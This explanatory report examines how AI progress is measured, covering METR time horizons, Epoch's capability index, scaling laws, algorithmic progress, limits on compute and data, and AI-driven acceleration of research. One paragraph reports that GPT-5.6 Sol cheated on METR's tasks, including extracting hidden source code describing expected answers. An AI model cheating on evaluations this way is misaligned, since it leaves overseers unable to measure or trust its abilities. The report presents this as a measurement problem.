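METR corrected its calculations in March 2026, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 14 hours to 12. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the recent pace. METR calculated the 89-day doubling time before the correction, which would lengthen it by only a few days.

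The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. The set it used until autumn 2026 had 228 tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of them were 16 hours or longer. If the curve were fitted only to five 20-hour tasks, with β equal to 1, completing two of them would give a model a horizon of 13 hours, and completing three would give it 30. METR therefore considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. Even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

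METR also had people complete only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates were 50% too high, the longest horizons would also be about 50% too long.

Reliability has not improved as clearly as the 50% horizon. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50% success, but on the trend or slightly below it at 80%. In August 2025, GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, while for Opus 4.6, before the correction, it was about 14 times. Opus 4.6 may be less consistent, or its 50% horizon may be overestimated because the tests included few long tasks. Some METR staff suspect the second explanation, according to comments on *METR Time Horizons*.

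Cheating can distort these measurements more than any of this. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs with cheating. METR considered none of these estimates a reliable measure of the model's ability.

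The new tasks address some of these problems but also show how narrow the measure is. A computer can check the answers to most of the original tasks, and developers can use the same kind of check to reward models in training. Work that requires judgment is harder to check this way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found a similar split inside AI companies earlier in the year. When progress was easy to check, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment.

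Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He has a good case on the level of ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. But the growth rate could still be right even if the level is overstated. If real work were always ten times as hard for AI as METR's tasks, horizons on real work would be a tenth as long but would double just as fast.

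### A faster line since April 2024

Epoch AI's index covers more subjects and does not use human working time. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is how steeply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the published scores at once.

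The method can compare models from different years because benchmarks overlap. Suppose an old model scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a harder one, and a new model scores 90% on the harder test and 10% on the hardest. With α set to 1, a score of 90% puts a model 2.2 units above a test, and 10% puts it 2.2 units below. The new model is therefore 4.4 units more capable than the old one, and the hardest test is 8.8 units harder than the easy one. Epoch AI then converts these units to its published scale.

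The best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, by Epoch AI's estimate from data up to the end of 2025. The rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI has also published a list of the models that set each record:

| Model | Date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
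| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, the record rose 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which brings the average since GPT-5 to about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's own estimate for the period since September 2024 is 14 points a year.

The same record can therefore truthfully be described as showing that AI progress has accelerated or that it is steady. Between April 2024 and September 2026, the index gained about 17 points more than it would have at the old rate, or two extra years of progress at that rate. But the yearly gain stayed at about 14 to 16 points over the same period. Whether AI progress is speeding up depends on the dates being considered. It clearly sped up in 2024, but the index gives little evidence that it continued to do so between then and September 2026.

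A modest acceleration might not show up in the index. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro a range of 153.0 to 157.2, and the ranges for most other recent record-setting models are about three to six points wide. If the scores at the start and end of a year are each uncertain by about two points, the gain for that year is uncertain by perhaps three. A rise in the yearly gain from 14 points to 17 would therefore be hard to detect.

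A recent result could be an early sign of a faster trend. Todd writes that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Outside estimates put the model roughly on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd thought the most likely explanations for the jump were chance or an unusually large increase in training compute. Anthropic had also been behind its rivals on the index, so part of the jump may have been catching up.

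The other sign is newer. Epoch AI's page on an older model, *GPT-5 mini*, lists the best score so far as 173, six points above Astra's score in September. At 14 points a year, that gain would take about five months. It took less than three, but the ranges of the two scores could account for much of the difference.

Unreleased models may also follow a different trend from public ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of improvement, but reports that Anthropic's internal models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

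A high score on the index does not guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, reached the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Do shrinking gains on MMLU show a slowdown?

MMLU, once the most widely quoted test of language models, is a multiple-choice exam with questions from 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. El Louadi (2025) points out in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the best score rose by 16.1 percentage points in 2021 but by only 3.6 in 2025. Over about the same period, yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He takes this as evidence of diminishing returns.

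A test with a maximum score produces this pattern even if models improve at a constant rate. Suppose a model starts with even odds of answering a question correctly and its odds double every year:

| Year | Odds of a correct answer | Score | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% | 13.3 points |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 8.9 points |
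| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 5.2 points |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97.0% | 2.9 points |

The yearly gain falls from 16.7 points to 2.9, much like the fall El Louadi reports, although the model in the table never slows down. On the real MMLU test, GPT-4 scored about 86% in March 2023, which left only about 14 points, so no later model could have repeated the gain of 2021. Some of the official answers in MMLU are also wrong, so the practical limit is below 100%.

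The spending figures do not support El Louadi's argument, because they cover the whole AI industry, whose goal was not to raise scores on one exam. The argument would be stronger with a measure that has no ceiling, such as the ECI. The ECI has risen by a constant number of points a year while training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so each point has taken more computing than the one before, much as each doubling of transistors per chip took more researchers.

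Models reach or approach the maximum score on newer tests much sooner. In ARC-AGI-2, models must work out the rule behind coloured grids from a few examples. Among four models on Epoch AI's page that were released in the summer of 2025, xAI's Grok 4 has the highest score, 16%. The best score is now 96%. Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains research-level mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini scored 12% on the corrected version in August 2025, and the best score is now 100%.

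These jumps are as easy to misread as the small gains on MMLU. Under Epoch AI's formula, when models improve steadily, their scores on a test rise slowly while it is far too hard for them, quickly around 50%, and slowly again near the top. Someone who follows one benchmark would see an acceleration and then a plateau, even if the models improved at a constant rate. The ECI can avoid this error only while researchers keep adding tests that the best models cannot yet pass. METR faced the same problem when it ran out of long tasks.

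### Two S-curves instead of one exponential

METR's horizons have no maximum, so the objection to MMLU does not apply to them. Ge and colleagues argue that they are levelling off anyway. They used METR's first results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their simpler version is a single S-curve:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. This curve has its inflection point in June 2025.

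The second version has separate curves for the base model, which comes from training on large amounts of text, and for the extra ability that comes from training it to reason:

h = γ₁ × base(d) × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning(d))

Both base(d) and reasoning(d) are S-curves, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The two parts multiply each other because reasoning helps a strong model much more than a weak one. By this account, base models improved exponentially until bigger ones became too expensive, and reasoning then drove further gains. The fitted curve for base models has its inflection point in November 2024, and the one for reasoning has its in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless somebody finds a breakthrough as important as reasoning.

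The simple S-curve fits the data very well, with an average squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. But this way of scoring favours the S-curve, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives every doubling equal weight. On the ordinary scale, only the latest models affect the error much. A curve that gives GPT-4 eight minutes instead of four is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes by 10% adds almost 190.

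Later models are a better test. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. The inflection point lies between those dates, and an S-curve is at half its ceiling there, so the ceiling is probably between three and four hours. METR's revised tasks gave longer horizons for the same models, which would raise the ceiling to about five or six hours. Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours in February 2026, the month Ge and colleagues published their paper. The bottom of its confidence interval is 5.3 hours, so that result could just about be noise. Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is much harder to explain as noise.

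The two-part model allows for more growth. METR's old trend, with a doubling every seven months, would have taken GPT-5's original horizon to almost seven hours by July 2026, or about ten hours on the revised tasks. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, so the reasoning part could have brought the total to about 20 hours, or somewhat more if base models still had room to improve. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly twice that two months later. The estimate is rough, and METR measured Astra with a newer set of tasks, but it found no sign of the flattening that the two-part model predicted for the second half of 2026.

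Ge and colleagues said that a breakthrough could prevent the plateau, so the failed forecast does not disprove their picture of one technology taking over from another. The failed forecast also does not explain why progress continued, but one reason may be that base models began to improve again.

### Pretraining: flat for years, then a steep improvement

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers measure success by log-perplexity, also called loss:

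log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. A score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, since e^−0.99 is 0.37.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its internal record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model scored about 0.76, which raises the typical probability to 47%. OpenAI writes that this was the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics.

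Mowshowitz, who read the values off OpenAI's graph for *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference in score between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The scores then improved steeply during 2026, starting with GPT-5.3. The fall from about 0.91 to 0.76 is nearly twice the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and most of it happened within a year.

Ge and colleagues therefore seem to have been right that base models had stopped improving much, at least at OpenAI, and wrong to expect this to continue. The record also weakens another of El Louadi's arguments, that a smooth curve of falling loss from 2012 to 2025 is evidence that AI has never accelerated. He calculated most of that curve from the growth of training compute, using a formula that makes loss fall smoothly as compute grows, so it could not have shown an acceleration even if one had occurred.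 OpenAI measured its models' loss directly and found a long flat stretch followed by a steep improvement.

The series has several weaknesses as a measure of AI progress in general:

- It covers one company, and the test data are OpenAI's own internal code. Mowshowitz notes that the amount of data is small, and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact.
- OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and an uncorrected graph would hide some of the progress after GPT-4. This could explain part of the flat stretch, but not the steep fall in 2026, unless the method changed again.
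- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Near that limit, a small improvement could represent a large gain in ability, which is the same problem as the ceiling on MMLU.
- PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

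Models from different companies are hard to compare because the companies use different test data and tokens. However, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model, which uses the same tokens as OpenAI's, on OpenAI's test set. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes it less likely that the improvement is specific to OpenAI's training, though this is only one model.

Perplexity also doesn't capture what models gain from reasoning before they answer. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the best ECI score rose by almost 30 points and time horizons went from minutes to hours, while log-perplexity hardly changed. The measures therefore show progress speeding up at different times, the ECI in 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, and OpenAI's pretraining record in 2026. Overall ability could have grown steadily through both periods if gains from reasoning slowed as gains from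 pretraining returned, but no published measure separates the two well enough to check.

OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. It gives automation a smaller role, but says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

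## Can more computing power and data keep AI progress going?

More computing power still makes AI models better, but each equal improvement takes several times as much compute as the last. Progress has stayed fast because training compute has grown about fivefold a year and methods and data have improved. Growth at that rate probably can't last until 2030, because electricity, chips and money would run short, but slower growth looks feasible.

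### How scaling laws work

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) falls as developers use more compute, more data or a larger model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form as

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute and A is a constant. The floor is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute a developer used. Loss above the floor is reducible error, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

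Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. To halve the reducible error, C^(−0.05) has to halve, so

new compute / old compute = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000

A developer therefore needs about a million times as much compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that takes 8.6 years.

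Later estimates of the compute needed are lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists exponents between 0.092 and 0.154, at which halving the reducible error takes about 1,900 and 90 times as much compute, respectively. Part of the difference arises because Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve without a floor, although they wrote that loss would have to flatten eventually. If loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5, that is a drop of 17% without a floor. With a floor of 1.9, the value that Gundlach and colleagues used, reducible error falls from 1.1 to 0.6, or 45%.

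Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of model size and data:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If a model is too small, more text barely improves it, and if a large model has too little text, many of its parameters are poorly trained. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They estimated that Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, should have had about 40 billion parameters and been trained on far more text.

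If model size and data grow equally, each grows with the square root of compute. Five times as much compute requires about 2.2 times as much text, which is why the supply of text matters.

These formulas are more useful for planning the next model than for predicting the performance of much larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to smaller training runs and tested it on larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Extending the trend from past models is therefore weak evidence about models trained with a thousand times more compute, whether the forecast is optimistic or pessimistic.

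### Why abilities can rise steadily all the same

Exponential growth in compute turns diminishing returns into a steady rate of improvement. If compute grows fivefold each year and the scaling exponent is 0.05, the reducible error falls by about 7.7% a year.

Benchmark scores show a similar relationship. In the study behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differed in size but shared the same training recipe. Capability rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

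capability = 0.168 × ln(compute) + b

The term b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Growing compute fivefold each year adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so compute accounts for roughly half of that gain and better methods and data for the other half.

A small fall in error can also bring a large gain on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers a model that completes each step of a task correctly with probability p. The longest task it can finish half the time has H steps, where

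p^H = 0.5

If a model must get every step of a task right, and gets each one right 99% of the time, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy that length rises to 138 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, while the length of task the model could finish grew tenfold. Real models are more complicated, because their accuracy changes over a long task and they can sometimes correct their own mistakes.

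Most of the growth in METR's time horizons must come from something other than larger training runs on text. If errors per step fell only as fast as reducible error, the length of task that AI can complete would double every 2.8 years, even with the most favourable exponent, 0.154. METR's horizons have been doubling about every four months. METR measures task length in human working time rather than steps, but the gap is too big for that difference to explain.

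### How fast are methods and data improving?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same result. If the requirement falls to a third in a year, the same amount of physical compute provides three times as much effective compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the older standard estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, they fitted a scaling law in which model size and data became more effective every year. The compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold improvement a year. Growth in compute still improved models more than better algorithms did.

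The benchmark study of December 2025 estimates algorithmic progress at about sixfold. This estimate depends heavily on the 0.168 in the formula above, which is the average of values from three Llama families. Using only the value from the first family gives fivefold, Llama 2 gives fourfold, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. If capability rises only slowly with compute, then compute explains less of the improvement between models, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is higher.

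*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports much faster progress. MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it picked out each model that reached that level with less compute than any earlier one, then drew a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

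Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was about tenfold a year, including training after pretraining, but he warned that his estimate might change from one day to the next.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
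| Benchmarks combined, up to 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around a guess of 20 for the following year |
| Ho's best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The 2024 range is probably too narrow. Epoch AI lists a later calculation with updated data that gives a range of 1.5 to 64. The original calculation also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low.

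Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between catching up with existing models and building better ones. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and used 3% of the compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. But it doesn't help anyone build the first model at a new level. The catch-up estimate is therefore much more useful for predicting how soon others can copy today's best model than for predicting how good next year's best model will be.

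Later models have also had more training aimed at benchmarks, and many use extra compute when they answer, which isn't included in training compute. Estimates based on only a few models are also noisy. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used perhaps a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year.

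Better data may account for more of these gains than better algorithms. Beren (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, but noted that reinforcement learning was a newer exception. Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models on combinations of model designs and text collections from different years. Switching from 2019 data to 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from 2019 designs to 2025 designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

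Their largest runs used about a ten-millionth of the compute of today's biggest models. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also point out that many design improvements made large training runs possible, which their measure doesn't count.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and removed improvements from it one at a time. Most had less than doubled its efficiency. All the tested changes together, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly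 overlap.

The switch to Transformers turned out to matter far more at large scale, because their loss falls faster as compute grows. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023:

- Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain.
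- Balancing model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended gives another 3.7-fold.
- Everything else they counted gives 2.6-fold.

The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in doublings, 88% of it comes from the first two changes, whose benefits grow with compute. A developer with a small budget would have gained less than 100-fold over the same period.

This makes a yearly rate of algorithmic progress hard to interpret. Suppose a company trains the same modern design every year with more compute each time. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year without any new invention, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at about twofold. Some of the progress that the other studies attribute to new ideas may therefore be the growing benefit of the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

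The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 calculations, while the conclusion concerns models that used about 10^22, a hundred thousand times more, so a small error in the slope would change the result a great deal. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data. But a separate review by a University of Chicago team, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

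If these findings hold, algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, so a slowdown in compute would slow it too. Compute could also limit how much automated researchers speed up progress.

### Plateau forecasts since 2022

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding. He also argued that bigger models would remain unreliable unless developers combined them with explicit rules and symbols. GPT-4 came out a year later and was far more capable than its predecessors. Marcus was right that models would remain unreliable, since current ones still make things up, but their abilities kept growing.

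CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted in early 2022 that growth in training compute would soon slow because of cost, the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors. The largest model of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model from 2012, or about 5.3-fold growth a year. The compute used to train frontier language models has since grown almost as fast. The obstacles were real, but CSET underestimated how much companies would pay to overcome them.

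Doubts returned in November 2024, when news outlets reported that the latest large training runs had disappointed their developers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* quotes Marcus and several people in the industry who thought the approach was reaching its limits, partly because the supply of text is finite. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "There is no wall." That December, Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and since left, told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining in its familiar form would end because there is only one internet to supply training data.

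GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as then its largest model, helps to show who was right. It scored 2.09 on the original capability scale of Ho and colleagues, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o. Their formula would predict that gain of 0.32 from nearly seven times as much compute with no improvement in methods. OpenAI has not said how much compute either model used, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain was normal or poor for the compute used. But o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier, scored 2.28, so training a model to reason had brought a bigger gain than building a larger one.

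Many people were disappointed again when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, because they had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 2.65, which was 0.14 above o3, released four months earlier. That was only slightly less than the gain of about 0.18 expected from the usual trend. GPT-5 scored 1.05 above GPT-4, but users had already seen most of that improvement in the models OpenAI released in between. GPT-5 also probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so it is poor evidence that larger training runs had stopped working.

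Sutskever said in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research. He did not predict a plateau. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would help but would not transform AI without new ideas.

The sceptics of 2024 were largely right about pretraining alone. OpenAI's own record shows little improvement in predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But they missed that compute could also be used for reinforcement learning and, at run time, for longer reasoning or larger groups of models. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with roughly ten times more training compute.

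Run-time compute has grown enormously since then. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes an August 2026 attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in which Claude wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics and proved a partial result. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run a few weeks later used about 4,000 times as many tokens. An outside estimate puts its cost at several million to about ten million dollars at list prices. Spending that much makes sense for a famous problem, but not for most everyday work.

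Even the forecast about pretraining held for only a few years, because OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026. More cautious forecasts have also failed. In a survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, experts gave even odds that AI would score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2030. AI has since scored 100% even on the benchmark's hardest tier.

These failures suggest that a convincing forecast of a plateau has to cover alternative methods as well as the one in use. They do not prove that progress will continue, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) says it may slow once reinforcement learning uses most of the available compute.

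### How far can the inputs grow by 2030?

Bengio and colleagues write that the largest training runs would grow about 3,000-fold by 2030 if the current trend of fivefold growth a year continued. They also give a lower figure of 125-fold, or about 2.6-fold a year over five years, based on forecasts that account for limits on energy, chips and data.

The table compares what each path would require in 2030. It assumes that a leading run now costs $500 million, as Bengio and colleagues report, and draws 150 megawatts, a plausible figure for a large run in 2025. It also assumes that chips keep improving at recent rates, with performance per dollar rising 49% a year and energy efficiency 40% a year, and that training runs don't get longer.

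| Requirement in 2030 | 125-fold growth | 3,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one training run | $8.5 billion | about $200 billion |
| Power for one training run | 3.5 gigawatts | about 84 gigawatts |
| Training text compared with now | 11 times | 55 times |

**Text.** *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Bengio and colleagues report that datasets have been growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 36 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in about 2027. The 11-fold increase in the table would take it to about 400 trillion, more than the estimated supply.

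Developers can train on the same text several times, or have models write new text. Patel and Han did not test how well model-written text works, which they consider a crucial open question. Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data, tasks whose results can be scored reliably. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data, including such tasks, in the billions of dollars. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that a shortage of data would slow AI-driven acceleration but not stop it. A shortage of public text therefore looks more likely to raise costs than to end progress, though nobody has shown that the substitutes work equally well in every field.

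A training run that draws 3.5 gigawatts needs about as much power as three or four large nuclear reactors produce. That is difficult to arrange at one site, but a company could divide the work among several. The 84 gigawatts on the faster path would be much harder to supply. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that all the world's data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 108 gigawatts. A single training run would take more than three quarters of that.

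**Chips.** Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that AI chips used about 15% of the capacity of the world's chip factories, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings. Recent growth in computing power sold and in performance per dollar implies that spending on AI chips rises about 1.7-fold a year. If factory use grows at the same rate, AI would need the entire 2025 capacity by early 2029. Redwood Research likewise expects compute growth to slow by about 2029, with AI progress slowing perhaps two or three years later. New factories would postpone the limit, but they take years to build.

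Planned data centres suggest slower growth. Epoch AI's figures for the largest sites imply little more than a doubling each year until January 2028. Companies can still train a larger model by linking sites or devoting more of their chips to one run. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, so the companies have some room to shift chips to the largest runs.

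Bengio and colleagues expect the next generation of training runs to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, a range that includes $8.5 billion. They report that Meta has announced plans to spend $65 billion on data centres and other computing infrastructure, and OpenAI $500 billion. A $200 billion training run would cost about three times what Meta plans to spend.

Funding could fall faster than any other input. A chip factory keeps working after investors lose confidence, but orders for new chips can drop within months. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may sharply reduce their investment if revenue doesn't justify it. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, those would also arrive more slowly, which would push back most AI timelines.

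## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal records in 2026 and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of its use of AI. The true figure could be well below or above two, and Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence METR found most useful. At OpenAI, AI agents also do far more of the work than at the start of the year, but the company's models have improved only slightly faster than the public trend.

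### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 staff and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training methods, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not ask to use the unreleased models, so they relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

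METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and the result also depends on how METR analysed the data.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
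| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's figure in its report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |

The other analysis choices include different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies. Brinsa reports that most of these versions of the analysis fit the data about equally well. If progress were 1.1 times as fast as before, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

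METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make later growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR's overall judgement also draws on non-public evidence. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the rate of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer or another model can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the conclusion.

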